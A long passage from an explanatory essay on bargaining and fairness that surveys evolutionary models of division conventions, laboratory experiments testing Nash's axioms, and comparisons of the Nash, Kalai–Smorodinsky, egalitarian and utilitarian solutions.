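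Alexander later answered D'Arms and colleagues with a spatial model of this general kind, in which players deal with their neighbours. That assumption is easier to defend than the assumption that greedy people seek each other out, but the model also assumes that people can see how well their neighbours are doing and copy the most successful.

### Visible groups

So far, apart from Young's landlords and tenants, the players have been unable to tell types of people apart. The custom of giving 70 per cent to the older party works only because people can see who is older.

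Suppose that everyone is either Green or Blue, and that colour does not affect payoffs. Greens demand 6 from Blues, Blues demand 4 from Greens, and people of the same colour demand 5 from each other. A Blue who asks a Green for 5 gets nothing, and a Green who asks a Blue for 5 gets 5 instead of 6, so neither has a reason to change. Each pair divides the full 10 dollars, so this convention avoids the waste that lowered the mixed population's average to 4.

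In a 1999 model by Robert Axtell, Joshua Epstein and Young, simulated people demanded 30, 50 or 70 per cent of a sum. They usually chose the demand with the highest expected payoff, given what they remembered of past opponents. When everyone looked alike, the population either settled on equal shares or stayed in an unsettled state in which people demanded 30 or 70. When people had visible colours and remembered how members of each colour had behaved, one colour could come to take 70 per cent in dealings with the other, even if each colour shared equally among its own members. Equal sharing was still the most stable state in the very long run, but the expected wait for it grew exponentially with the length of people's memories.

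In *The Origins of Unfairness* (2019), the philosopher Cailin O'Connor argues that unequal conventions between groups such as men and women can arise without prejudice or any difference in ability, as long as people can see who belongs to which group and learn to treat the groups differently. Group size alone can put a minority at a disadvantage. Its members deal with the majority more often than most majority members deal with them, so the minority adapts first. If the majority is equally likely to demand 4, 5 or 6, the minority's best response is to demand 4, which always earns 4, while demanding 5 earns 3.33 on average. Once the minority settles on 4, the majority learns to demand 6.

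### Two people who learn from each other

Conventions can also form between two people who meet repeatedly. The philosopher Peter Vanderschraaf has modelled bargainers who reason inductively, predicting the other person's next demand from past ones, and found that they can learn a variety of conventions.

In a simple version, Ada and Ben each begin by treating demands of 4, 5 and 6 as equally likely, as if they had seen each one once. They add each new demand to the tally and choose the demand with the highest expected payoff. At first both demand 4, which is safe. After seeing a few demands of 4 they switch to 5, and from the fourth meeting at the latest both demand 5 every time. If Ada instead begins as though she had seen Ben demand 4 eight times and 5 and 6 once each, while Ben begins as though he had seen Ada demand 6 eight times and 4 and 5 once each, she demands 6 and he demands 4.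 Each meeting then confirms what both expected. Equal sharing results here from identical starting expectations, as it does from identical patience in Rubinstein's model.

### Competition between whole rules

People may apply a general rule, such as Nash's, to many bargaining problems, since they don't learn a separate convention for every sum of money. Bruner (2018), in *Bargaining and the dynamics of divisional norms*, examined populations that use Nash's rule, the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, the egalitarian rule or the utilitarian rule, which chooses the agreement with the largest total payoff. He measured payoffs in resources rather than utility so that he could apply all four rules to the same figures.

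If two people whose rules disagree get nothing, each rule can survive once everybody uses it, because a newcomer with a different rule keeps failing to agree with the others. Bruner therefore let people keep bargaining after their rules disagree. Suppose Bob's rule gives Bob 3 and Rob 5, while Rob's rule gives them 4 each. Neither rule gives Bob more than 4 or Rob more than 5, so they cross out every agreement that gives either of them more than these amounts and apply their rules again to what remains.

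When options are crossed out, rules that satisfy independence of irrelevant alternatives still select the same outcome, because it remains available. These include Nash's rule, the egalitarian rule and the utilitarian rule. The outcome selected by the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule changes, because it depends on the most that each party could get, which has now fallen. Each round of crossing out moves that outcome closer to the other party's choice.

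Under this procedure, Bruner proved that the utilitarian rule is the only one of the four that no small group of newcomers can outperform, whatever mix of problems the population faces. People are equally likely to be on either side of a problem, so a rule that maximises the total payoff also maximises its users' average payoff. Newcomers using the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule can displace egalitarians in some cases, because they give way to egalitarians but do better when they meet each other. Utilitarians can then displace the newcomers.

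The advantage depends on people being equally likely to occupy either position. If one group usually held the position the utilitarian rule favoured, the other group would have a reason to resist the rule. The result also does little to explain 50–50 in the simplest case. When Ada and Ben divide 100 dollars, every division that uses all the money has the same total, so the utilitarian rule gives no reason to prefer an equal one.

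### Does explaining a convention justify it?

Binmore (2006) claims that fairness norms evolved as a way to select among the many efficient equilibria of the repeated "game of life" that our ancestors played. *A morality evolutionary game theory can model* (2026) traces this approach to David Hume, who thought that "the sense of moral good and evil follows upon justice and injustice". In his view, people first establish conventions and then come to approve of those who keep them.

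A history like this could explain why Ada and Ben judge 50–50 to be fair, but it would not show that they are right. The same process would lead people in the other town to approve of 70–30, and could lead both Greens and Blues to approve of a rule that gives Greens more. If the way a convention spread were enough to justify it, all of these conventions would be justified.

Alexander and Skyrms derive the equal split from two principles of justice, not from their simulations. One principle requires that no alternative be better for everyone, and the other requires that people in symmetric positions get symmetric shares. The simulations address how people might come to demand equal shares. That explanation does weaken one argument for the equal split, though. If people would approve of whatever custom they had grown up with, their approval of equal shares is poor evidence that equal shares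 are right.

A conventionalist can reply that there is no further question, because "fair" describes the practice people rely on to divide gains without a fight. Asking whether the practice is really fair is then like asking whether it is really correct to drive on the right. A convention still gives people reasons to act. If Ben is going to ask for 50 dollars, Ada would harm them both by asking for 60. Conventionalists can also criticise some conventions by the interests of the people who follow them. In the mixture where some people ask for 4 dollars and others ask for 6, everyone gets 4 on average when they could all have 5, so everyone has a reason to want to change it.

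Unlike choosing a side of the road to drive on, choosing one division over another always favours some people. The Green and Blue convention wastes nothing and Greens would lose by changing it, so mutual benefit gives no argument against it. The conventionalist can accept that Blues have an interest in changing the rule but no grounds to call it unfair. Or the conventionalist can object that nobody chose their colour and that Greens would reject the rule if they might have been Blue. That objection relies on impartiality, which would have to come from somewhere other than the convention.

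## How do people divide gains in experiments?

Two interchangeable people might split a gain evenly because they are equally patient, because 50–50 is a shared focal point, or because it is the custom, so we can't infer the reason from the split alone. Experiments are more informative when the bargainers differ in one respect, such as the size of their prizes or what each would get without an agreement, because they then have to choose between different kinds of equality.

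### Identical positions

In the mid-1970s, Nydegger and Owen seated pairs of undergraduates at a table and asked them to divide a dollar. *Scale Changes and Shared Information in Bargaining* (Roth and Malouf, 1982) reports that all ten pairs took 50 cents each. Ten other pairs, in which one person could receive no more than 60 cents, also all took 50 cents each. This fits the axiom of independence of irrelevant alternatives, but it is an easy test because no one took more than 60 cents even without the limit.

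Navarro and Veszteg (2020), in *On the empirical validity of axioms in unstructured bargaining*, ran a much larger experiment with 102 participants in Paris and 108 in Tokyo, almost all students. Each pair played two chicken farmers dividing 150 hens. They earned a euro cent or a yen for every egg, and had five minutes to chat and exchange offers by computer. In the first round, the only fully symmetric one, every hen laid one egg, and each farmer would keep 30 hens if the talks failed. Forty-four of the 51 pairs in Paris and 50 of the 54 in Tokyo agreed on equal numbers of hens, though four of those Paris pairs left some hens unclaimed. Navarro and Veszteg attributed the exceptions to confusion. One Paris participant got 130 hens by persuading her partner that they could even things out later, although everyone changed partners after each round.

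Equal positions don't guarantee equal shares when a group has time to develop habits. When Andreas Ortmann and several co-authors ran an experiment on a symmetric bargaining game, some groups developed conventions of unequal division even though their members had started with the same endowments. Symmetry therefore describes very well how strangers divide gains at a first meeting, but it doesn't rule out a custom like a 70–30 split.

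### Equal money or equal utility?

Nydegger and Owen also had ten pairs each divide 60 poker chips, with each chip worth 1 cent to one player and 2 cents to the other. All ten pairs split them 40 to 20, so that each player got 40 cents. If utility is proportional to money, Nash's solution gives each player 30 chips, just as it gave Ada and Ben 50 vouchers each. One player would then get 30 cents and the other 60.

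Game theorists did not find this convincing. *Nash Bargaining*, a set of lecture slides on these experiments, explains that the design assumes everybody has the same utility for money, while Nash's theory describes all the differences between people as differences in utility. An experimenter who doesn't know the players' utilities can't determine Nash's solution.

Roth and Malouf (1979), in *Game-theoretic models and the role of information in bargaining*, avoided the problem by using binary lottery games. Two players bargain over how to divide 100 lottery tickets. Each ticket gives a player a 1 per cent chance of winning their own prize, and the two prizes may differ. If the players can't agree, neither wins a prize.

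1. The zero and unit of utility are arbitrary, so we can set a player's utility at 1 for winning the prize and 0 for not winning it.
2. The utility of a gamble is the average of the utilities of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Forty tickets are therefore worth 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.4.
3. A player's utility always equals the chance of winning, whether the player is cautious or reckless and whatever the size of the prize.

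Making one player's prize bigger changes only the unit of that player's utility. Nash's solution therefore gives each player 50 lottery tickets, whatever the prizes are and whether or not the players know each other's prizes.

The table shows the average number of tickets by which the player with the smaller prize came out ahead, as Roth and Malouf summarised the results in 1982. (When the prizes were equal, it shows the lead of the player whom they labelled player 1.)

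| | Both prizes 1 dollar | Prizes of 1.25 and 3.75 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Players knew only their own prize (8 pairs) | 0 | −2.5 |
| Players knew both prizes (11 pairs) | 0 | 34.6 |
| Lead that would equalise expected money | 0 | 50 |

Players who knew only their own prizes behaved much as Nash's solution implies. When they knew both prizes, they moved about two thirds of the way from an equal split of the tickets towards equal expected money, which would have required giving 75 tickets to the player with the smaller prize and 25 to the other. The smaller-prize player's lead was only 21.6 tickets when the other player could receive no more than 60. That limit allowed both 50–50 and 75–25 splits, so it should not have mattered, but results varied so widely among the 11 pairs that the drop may be due to chance.

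The method relies on people treating a 40 per cent chance as exactly twice as good as a 20 per cent chance. *Money Does Not Induce Risk Neutral Behavior, but Binary Lotteries Do even Worse*, a 1999 paper by Selten and two co-authors, disputes this. But odd attitudes to probability can't easily explain the difference between the rows, because the tickets and prizes were the same in both.

Another possibility is that knowing both prizes gave the player with the smaller one something to argue with. *Expectations and Reputations in Bargaining* (Roth and Schoumaker, 1982) describes a 1981 experiment in which Roth, Malouf and Murnighan tested this. They stated the prizes in chips, whose cash value could differ between the players. A player who knows that the other's prize contains three times as many chips can make the same arguments as one who knows that it contains three times as many dollars.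 Yet players who knew the numbers of chips but not the other side's cash values split the tickets about equally, and the split shifted only when they knew the cash values. The players seem to have shared a belief that equal money matters, but no such belief about chips.

In the 1979 experiment, either both players knew both prizes or neither did. Roth and Murnighan (1982), in *The Role of Information in Bargaining*, separated the effects of each player's knowledge. One player could win 20 dollars and the other 5 dollars, so their expected winnings were equal if the 5-dollar player got 80 of the 100 tickets. Agreements clustered around 50–50 and 20–80, and Roth and Schoumaker report that the outcome depended mainly on whether the 5-dollar player knew both prizes.

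This counts against the simplest explanation of the results, that people dislike unequal winnings. 20-dollar players who disliked them could have offered 80 tickets whenever they knew both prizes, even if the other player didn't. It seems more likely that 20-dollar players gave way when the other player claimed equal money but seldom offered it themselves.

Roth and Murnighan also varied whether the information was common knowledge, meaning that both players knew who had which information, knew that the other knew it, and so on. In half the games, shared instructions told both players who would learn what. In the other half, players heard only that their opponent might or might not know their prize. The *Nash Bargaining* slides give the percentage of games that ended without an agreement:

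| Who knew both prizes | Common knowledge | Not common knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Neither player | 14% | 8% |
| Only the 20-dollar player | 20% | 17% |
| Only the 5-dollar player | 19% | 33% |
| Both players | 17% | 26% |

Pairs failed to agree more often when players were unsure what the other side knew, but only in games where the 5-dollar player knew both prizes. Perhaps those players asked for more than half the tickets, and their opponents held out for 50 because they could plausibly claim not to know why. Whatever the reason, up to a third of these pairs ended with nothing over a question that Nash's theory treats as irrelevant.

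Scale invariance can fail even between people who don't know each other's payoffs, as long as they can both see the change of scale. For their 1982 paper, Roth and Malouf had 92 business students divide chips directly. In one game, the two players had 100 chips to share. In another, player 1 gave up two chips for each chip player 2 received, so player 1 could have up to 150 or player 2 up to 75. If players split the 100 chips equally in the first game, scale invariance requires 75 chips for player 1 and 37.5 for player 2 in the second, a gap of 37.5. Players who knew only the cash value of their own chips instead took about 50 each, with an average gap of 2 to 7 chips, depending on the version.

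When both players knew that a chip was worth 1 cent to one of them and 3 cents to the other, they again moved towards equal money. Of the 41 efficient agreements, 37 lay between equal chips and equal money. So people tend to equalise whatever quantity both can see, and when they can see two, they often compromise between them.

### What a better alternative is worth

By Nash's formula, an extra dollar in Ned's disagreement payoff raised his share by 50 cents, and an extra dollar in Homer's lowered it by 50 cents. Anbarci and Feltovich have twice tested whether the sizes of these two effects add up to 1, as the formula predicts. In a 2013 study, they drew each player's disagreement payoff at random from between 5 and 45 per cent of the sum at stake. The effects added up to about 0.4 in the Nash demand game and about 0.6 when players could exchange offers freely for a fixed time.

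People may make little use of an advantage they did not earn. In *How fully do people exploit their bargaining position?* (2017), Anbarci and Feltovich had 176 participants at the University of Aberdeen earn their disagreement payoffs by converting letters into numbers, at 15 pence a word. Pairs then bargained over 10 pounds. One member of each pair had shorter words to convert and usually earned more. In about a quarter of the pairs, that person earned more than 5 pounds, so an even split would have left them worse off than no agreement. The table gives the estimated sum of the two effects.

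| | Demand game | Free exchange of offers |
|---|---|---|
| Neither person had more than 5 pounds without an agreement | 0.27 | 0.67 |
| One person had more than 5 pounds without an agreement | 0.70 | 0.82 |

Only the 0.82 figure is statistically compatible with the theoretical value of 1. Earning the payoffs seems to have made little difference, though the two studies also differed in other ways, and a later experiment by Feltovich found a small effect.

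The even split explains much of the shortfall. When neither person had more than 5 pounds to fall back on, 54 per cent of agreements in the demand game and 42 per cent of those reached by exchanging offers were exactly 50–50. When one person did, the figures fell to 5 and 8 per cent. Players were drawn to the even split most strongly when they had to coordinate without communicating. This fits Schelling's account, but Anbarci and Feltovich leave open whether the cause is focal points or a concern for fairness.

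The results also lie between the predictions of two theories. Splitting the difference implies a combined effect of 1 in every row. The alternating-offers rule for outside options, which did well in *An outside option experiment*, implies an effect of 0 in the top row and 1 in the bottom row. Navarro and Veszteg call the division it predicts "deal-me-out", meaning that people split the money equally unless someone's alternative is worth more than an equal share. Of the six solutions they compared, deal-me-out came closest on average to what their pairs agreed, although the most common agreement was an equal split.

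Some of the chicken farmers accepted less than they could have got by walking away, contrary to deal-me-out. In one round, a farmer whose hens laid two eggs each would have kept 90 hens, worth 180 cents, if the talks failed. The other farmer would have kept 30 hens, worth 30 cents. Splitting the money equally gave them 100 cents each. In slightly more than half of the agreements in this round, somebody accepted less than their alternative was worth. Navarro and Veszteg found that most such agreements came from pairs in which the person with the poorer alternative opened by proposing equal money and refused to take less.

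In 64 per cent of the pairs that failed to agree, the person with the poorer alternative would not accept less money than the partner, even when the partner had offered more than that person would get from a breakdown. A purely self-interested bargainer would have accepted such an offer rather than carry out a threat to refuse it. But equal division became rare in rounds where it would have cost the person with the better alternative 62 per cent or more of that alternative.

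*A General Experiment on Bargaining in Demand Games with Outside Options* (Kahn and Murnighan, 1993) varied patience, outside options, the risk of breakdown and who moved first. The game-theoretic predictions mostly failed, and the outcomes were often inefficient. People without an outside option demanded more than the theory predicted, and those with one seemed to expect this. Even so, the actual differences were larger where the theory predicted larger ones. Anbarci and Feltovich calculate that behaviour changed by 48 to 88 per cent of the predicted amount, depending on the measure.

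### How much will people give up for equality?

When two people divide a fixed sum, sharing it equally doesn't reduce the total, but in some problems it does. In one game that Roth and Malouf report, the best the players could do was a 60 per cent chance of a prize for one and a 30 per cent chance for the other. They could have equalised their chances only by halving the first player's. Seventeen of the 19 pairs chose 60 and 30, and only one chose 30 each.

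Galeotti, Montero and Poulsen (2018), in *Efficiency versus Equality in Bargaining*, studied this choice with 112 participants at the University of East Anglia. Each pair had two minutes to chat and agree on one contract from a short list, and got nothing if they failed. Contracts paid each person in points worth 5 pence each. In one set of games, the list contained a contract with equal payoffs and two unequal contracts that each gave 40 points to one person and 120 to the other. The last column shows what happened when only one of the unequal contracts was on the list.

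| Points each from the equal contract | Chose equal | Chose unequal | No agreement | Chose equal when the list had one unequal contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 95% | 4% | 2% | 93% |
| 70 | 83% | 17% | 0% | 91% |
| 60 | 79% | 13% | 9% | 64% |
| 50 | 46% | 43% | 11% | 32% |
| 40 | 4% | 85% | 11% | 5% |

If players are self-interested, Nash's solution selects the equal contract when it gives each player 70 points, because 70 × 70 is more than 40 × 120. When the equal contract gives each player 60, the solution selects an unequal one. Most pairs still chose equality at 60 points, and nearly half did at 50. Almost nobody insisted on it at 40, where the worse-off player lost nothing by accepting an unequal contract.

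People chose the equal contract less often when the unequal ones became more unequal. With the equal contract fixed at 50 points each, 71 per cent chose it when the alternatives paid 40 and 70, but only 36 per cent did when they paid 40 and 240. When the only alternative to the equal contract paid 60 and 240, all but one of the 56 pairs chose that alternative, and the remaining pair failed to agree. People who wouldn't accept 40 against 120 when they could both have had 80 accepted a more unequal contract when it paid both of them more than the equal one.

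When there were two mirror-image unequal contracts to choose from, many pairs played rock-paper-scissors through the chat window to decide who would get the larger payoff. The result was not binding, but the loser almost always honoured it. Pairs hardly ever did this when there was only one unequal contract. Rock-paper-scissors gives each player an equal chance of winning 120 points or losing and getting 40, for an average of 80. Even someone with Ben's square-root utility would prefer this lottery to 50 points for certain. The 46 per cent of pairs who took 50 each therefore gave up an average of 30 points per player, perhaps because they didn't trust the loser to honour the result, or because they wanted equal payoffs rather than equal chances.

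The last column of the table is hard to reconcile with independence of irrelevant alternatives. Under that axiom, a pair that chooses 50 points each from three contracts should still choose it when one of the others is removed. In the experiment, the proportion choosing it fell from 46 to 32 per cent. The proportion choosing the equal contract fell in most of the comparisons, though not when that contract paid 70 points. Galeotti and colleagues suggest that an equal contract is attractive partly as a compromise between two contracts that favour opposite sides, and that it no longer looks like a compromise when one of those is missing.

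### Can experimenters train people to expect another split?

Roth and Schoumaker tried to create in the laboratory the kind of matching expectations that Schelling had imagined behind an 80–20 split. Thirty undergraduates each played 25 binary lottery games in which one player's prize was 40 dollars and the other's was 10. Each game followed Harsanyi's short version of Zeuthen's model, in which players who made incompatible demands had one chance to concede.

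For the first 15 games, two of the three groups played against a computer without knowing it. One group's computer opponents steered them towards equal expected money, with 20 tickets for the 40-dollar player and 80 for the 10-dollar player. The other group's computer opponents steered them towards a 50–50 split of the tickets. The third group played against one another throughout. In the last ten games, everyone played real opponents within their own group and could see how each opponent had fared in recent games.

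In games that ended in agreement, the 40-dollar players received an average of 27 tickets in the group trained on 20–80, 50 in the group trained on 50–50, and 43 in the untrained group. These differences did not fade over the ten games. Each trained group failed to agree in 9 of its 50 games, compared with 15 of 50 for the untrained group, but that difference was not statistically significant. With only ten people in each group and ten games, we can't tell whether the habits would have lasted. The results are still good evidence against the view that payoffs and available moves alone determine what rational people agree on, because both were the same for all three groups.

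Binmore, Swierzbinski and colleagues (1993), in *Focal Points and Bargaining*, tested how stable such habits are over a longer period. They conditioned groups of people to use one of four bargaining solutions, then had them play a version of Nash's bargaining game many times. In the long run, the median player behaved as though optimising, which does not determine the division in the demand game. *Focal points in experimental bargaining games*, a review, cites both studies as evidence that an equilibrium can persist once induced by experimenters. It adds that precedents may also affect what players think is right, which makes it hard to separate what people expect from what they consider fair.

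### Small stakes and student subjects

These experiments involved little money. Navarro and Veszteg's Paris participants earned an average of 11.25 euros for a 90-minute session, plus 7 euros for turning up. The farmer who accepted 100 cents instead of 180 gave up 80 cents for equality. Someone choosing between 180,000 euros and 100,000 might well refuse the equal split. The rounds in which equality became too expensive don't settle the matter, because they varied its cost only as a share of a small sum. Low stakes also make it cheap to reject an insulting offer.

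The similar results from Paris and Tokyo suggest that a preference for equal money is not peculiar to one country. But both samples consisted mostly of university students in their early twenties who had volunteered for an experiment. This is a particular problem for testing conventionalism, because none of these studies recruited the critical population, one that had grown up with an unequal custom such as giving 70 per cent to the older party. Most of them also had people bargain anonymously through computers, which hid age, sex and status, features that unequal customs tend to depend on.

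### Which of Nash's axioms hold up?

Navarro and Veszteg designed their 12 rounds to test the axioms one at a time. They concluded that their data support efficiency, symmetry and independence of irrelevant alternatives, but not scale invariance, which they rejected. They also found support for monotonicity, the requirement that a person not end up better off because their own options have become worse.

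The agreements are strong evidence for efficiency, since 99 per cent of them used all 150 hens. But 14 per cent of pairs failed to agree and so lost gains that both could have had. The odds of an agreement were about 40 per cent lower in rounds where equal money would have left somebody worse off than no agreement.

To test independence of irrelevant alternatives, they imposed a heavy tax on one farmer's earnings above a level that pairs had not been reaching without it. The tax made no significant difference, as the axiom requires. This doesn't necessarily contradict Galeotti and colleagues' finding. Hens can be divided in many ways, so a tax on the extremes leaves many options on either side of the equal division, whereas removing one of three contracts leaves the equal contract at the edge of the list. The axiom may therefore hold when a good can be divided finely but fail when people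 choose from a short list.

The evidence against scale invariance is the clearest. When one farmer's hens laid two eggs each and the other's laid one, and each farmer would have kept 30 hens without an agreement, scale invariance required 75 hens each, as in the symmetric round. Most pairs instead gave 50 hens to the farmer with the better layers and 100 to the other, so that both earned 100 cents. Across all the rounds, farmers got about 16 fewer hens for each extra egg per hen. In two thirds of the agreements in the round with unequal layers, someone got less than they would have received on average from a fair coin toss over who got the best possible deal. Nash's solution always gives both farmers at least that average.

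In a later study, *On welfarism and scale invariance* (2025), Navarro and Veszteg asked whether people bargain over utility, as Nash assumed, or over something they can observe, such as money. They varied both the payoffs and what the parties knew about each other. Their conference abstract, *On scale invariance*, reports that scale invariance held when the relevant information was private, and when rescaling moved only the lowest and highest points of the utility scale. It failed when rescaling changed the units. They concluded that there is little empirical support for solutions that depend on abstract units of utility, which are hard to observe.

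## Equal in what? How do the rival symmetric solutions differ?

When one chicken farmer's hens laid two eggs each and the other's laid one, Nash's solution required equal numbers of hens, but most pairs equalised their earnings. Economists have proposed several other solutions that, like Nash's, divide evenly between interchangeable people. These solutions equalise different things, so symmetry isn't enough to choose between them when people are not interchangeable.

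### Three rivals to Nash's solution

Let *g*₁ and *g*₂ be the parties' gains. Let *m*₁ and *m*₂ be the most each could gain from an agreement that leaves the other no worse off than under disagreement.

- The **Kalai–Smorodinsky solution** is the efficient agreement at which *g*₁/*m*₁ = *g*₂/*m*₂. Each party gets the same fraction of its largest possible gain.
- The **egalitarian solution** is the efficient agreement at which *g*₁ = *g*₂.
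- The **utilitarian solution** is the agreement with the largest total, *g*₁ + *g*₂.

Kalai and Smorodinsky proposed the first of these in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (1975), although Howard Raiffa had suggested it in 1953. They kept Nash's efficiency, symmetry and scale invariance but replaced independence of irrelevant alternatives with individual monotonicity. Under this axiom, Ben must not end up worse off when new agreements become possible and the most that Ada could gain stays the same.

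Their proof reverses Nash's. Nash drew a symmetric problem around the actual one, solved it, and then removed the extra agreements. Kalai and Smorodinsky rescale the utilities so that each party's best possible gain is 1, then draw a symmetric problem inside the actual one that touches its edge at the point where both get the same fraction of that gain. Symmetry and efficiency select this point in the smaller problem. By monotonicity, adding the remaining agreements can't make either party worse off. It also can't make either better off without harming the other, so the solution stays at the same point.

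The egalitarian solution satisfies a stronger condition, that nobody loses when more agreements become possible. Kıbrıs reports Ehud Kalai's 1977 proof that it is the only symmetric solution to do so, provided that changing the zero of a person's utility doesn't affect the agreement and that no other agreement is better for everyone. This last condition is slightly weaker than efficiency, because equal gains sometimes leave one person with less than they could have had at no loss to the other. In the experiment where the best available chances of a prize were 60 and 30 per cent, for example, the egalitarian solution gives each person 30 per cent.

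According to Pivato's *Twofold Optimality of the Relative Utilitarian Bargaining Solution* (2007), Roger Myerson showed in 1981 that the utilitarian solution is the only one with a kind of "time independence". Under this solution, it makes no difference whether the parties settle before or after they learn which of several possible problems they face.

Suppose a coin toss will decide whether each dollar is worth 1 unit of utility to Ada and half a unit to Ben, or the other way round. If they wait for the toss and then split 100 dollars equally, each expects 37.5 units. If they agree beforehand that whoever values the money more will take all of it, each expects 50. Nash's solution selects the second plan if they bargain before the toss, but the equal split if they bargain after it. The utilitarian solution gives all the money to whoever values it more in both cases.

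### Two problems that separate them

Suppose instead that there is no toss and Ada and Ben have 100 dollars to divide. Each dollar gives Ada 1 unit of utility and Ben half a unit. If Ada gets *x* dollars, the product of their gains is *x*(100 − *x*)/2, which is largest at 50, so the Nash solution is an even split. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is also 50–50, since each gets half of the most they could have had. Equal gains require *x* = (100 − *x*)/2, so Ada gets about 33 dollars, Ben gets about 67, and each gains about 33 units of utility. The utilitarian solution gives Ada everything, because each dollar moved from Ben to Ada adds half a unit to the total.

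In the second problem, both get 1 unit from each dollar, but Ben can use only 50 dollars, perhaps because he is buying something that costs that much. The Nash and egalitarian solutions both split the money 50–50. Ada's best possible gain is now twice Ben's, so the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives her about 67 dollars and him about 33, which is two thirds of the most each could get.

| Solution | Ada gets twice as much utility per dollar | Ben can use only 50 dollars |
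|---|---|---|
| Nash | 50–50 | 50–50 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 50–50 | 67–33 |
| Egalitarian | 33–67 | 50–50 |
| Utilitarian | 100–0 | Any split that gives Ben 50 or less |

Both sides in the second problem can make a case. Gul and Pesendorfer (2020), in *Lindahl Equilibrium as a Collective Choice Rule*, imagine Ann and Bob dividing a peanut butter cake and a chocolate cake. Ann likes both equally, and Bob is allergic to peanuts. Bob can argue that without his allergy they would each have got one cake, so he should have the chocolate one. This is the reasoning behind Nash's solution. Ann can argue that the peanut butter cake is hers in any case because Bob can't eat it, so they should split only the chocolate cake evenly, which would give her three quarters of the total. The solution that Micha Perles and Michael Maschler proposed in 1981 gives this division. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution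 lies in between, giving Ann a third of the chocolate cake.

Gul and Pesendorfer define a set of equitable outcomes rather than choosing one solution. Each outcome in the set would be the obvious equal division in some simpler problem that offers the parties more. For two people, the set always includes Nash's solution, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and the one that favours Ann.

How much money a person loses by being risk-averse also depends on the solution. When Ben had square-root utility and Ada's was proportional to money, Nash's solution gave him 33 of the 100 dollars. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives him 38.

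### Can better options make someone worse off?

The main objection to Nash's solution is that a party can end up worse off when the available agreements improve. Kapeller and Steinerberger (2017), in *Stability, Fairness and Random Walks in the Bargaining Problem*, describe a case in which Nash's solution at first gives each party 0.7. When more agreements become possible, it gives the first party 0.8 and the second 0.65.

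Suppose Ada and Ben can choose payoffs of (1, 0), (0.7, 0.7) or (0, 1), or any lottery over them. Nash's solution picks (0.7, 0.7), where the product of their payoffs is largest, at 0.49. If (0.8, 0.65) also becomes available, Nash's solution moves there because the product is 0.52. Ben's payoff falls from 0.7 to 0.65, even though he can now get at least as much as before, and sometimes more, for any payoff Ada might demand. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution stays at (0.7, 0.7) because the most each could get is still 1.

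Ben could reasonably ask why he should end up with less when he and Ada can achieve more together. Under Nash's solution, the reason is that the new agreement raises Ada's gain by about 14 per cent and lowers his by only about 7. Whether that justifies his loss depends on whether he has a claim to what he would have received without the improvement.

Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, adding possible agreements never lowers Ben's share as long as Ada's best possible gain stays the same, but it can if her best possible gain rises. Suppose Ada and Ben are dividing 100 dollars and at first neither can use more than 50, so each gets 50 under every solution. Then Ada finds a use for all 100. Every earlier agreement is still possible, but Ben's share falls from 50 to 33 under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. He keeps 50 under Nash's solution and the egalitarian solution.

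Nash's defence of independence also applies here. If Ben could use all the money, symmetry would give him 50 dollars. His limit rules out only splits such as 30–70, which neither of them was going to choose. If they both regarded 50–50 as fair, they should have been willing to give those splits up. It is strange for Ben to lose 17 dollars because those splits are ruled out.

A supporter of the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution would answer that options that aren't chosen can still support a claim. At 50–50, Ben gets everything he could want and Ada gets half. Kapeller and Steinerberger note that critics have attacked independence since Luce and Raiffa's 1957 textbook, and they cite the view that no powerful argument supports it. They also quote the economist William Thomson, who thought most economists adopted Nash's solution because it is easy to calculate.

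The argument for independence is better if the parties are bargaining rather than asking for a fair ruling. Kıbrıs describes a game, analysed by Eric van Damme in 1986, in which each party names a bargaining solution. If the solutions give different results, the parties cross out agreements and try again, as in Bruner's model of competing rules.

Suppose that Ben can use only 50 dollars, Ada names the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, and Ben names Nash's. Ada's solution gives her 67, so they rule out anything higher for her. Because her best possible gain has fallen from 100 to 67, her solution gives her only 57 in the next round, then 53, and eventually 50. Nash's solution gives each of them 50 in every round. Van Damme proved that, for a large class of solutions, the only equilibrium is for both parties to name Nash's. This is a reason to expect self-interested bargainers to use it, but it doesn't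 show that Ada was wrong to ask for more.

Kapeller and Steinerberger offer an argument on the other side. They imagine a divorcing couple who will apply a bargaining solution to all their property except one vase, which a court will award at random. The ruling slightly changes what each spouse would have without an agreement. In one of their examples, Nash's solution gives one spouse the most that spouse could get and the other only half of the possible gain. The second spouse gains on average from going to court, and so has a reason to take other items there too. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, this incentive still exists but is much weaker.

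### Can we compare two people's utilities?

The egalitarian and utilitarian solutions for the first problem depend on the claim that a dollar gives Ada twice as much utility as it gives Ben. The usual definition of utility does not support this claim, because each person's units are arbitrary. Pivato points out that a party could therefore manipulate the utilitarian solution by rescaling their declared utilities.

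Rescaling one person's utility can change the answer a lot. Ben's square-root utility for 100 dollars is 10, while Ada's is 100. On these scales, the egalitarian solution gives Ada 9.51 dollars. If we multiply Ben's utility by 10, so that his scale also runs up to 100, it gives her about 62 dollars. Scale invariance rules out this dependence. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions both satisfy it, so they give 50–50 in the first problem whatever scales we use for the two people's utilities.

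But people do compare utilities between individuals. If Ada has just eaten and Ben has not eaten all day, many people would say that Ben should get more of a loaf, and their judgment is not about which gambles he would accept. Rachmilevitch (2012), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, observes that the traditional ideas of equal gains and greatest total utility are meaningful only if we can make such comparisons. Shapley (1967), in *Utility Comparison and the Theory of Games*, argued that bargaining itself makes the strength of people's wants comparable, because they must decide how badly they want something as well as what they want.

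Even if we can compare utilities, it is not obvious which split is fair. In *A Perspective-Invariant Approach to Nash Bargaining*, Nalebuff recalls negotiating with a company about 2,000 times the size of his own over how to share savings of 5 million dollars. The larger company asked for 4 million, arguing that money mattered much less to it, so it needed more to gain as much as the smaller company would. Nalebuff's side replied that if the money mattered so little, the larger company could easily give up 4 million. Both sides accepted the same comparison of utilities, but the larger company wanted equal gains, while Nalebuff's side wanted equal sacrifices, measured from the best that each could hope for.

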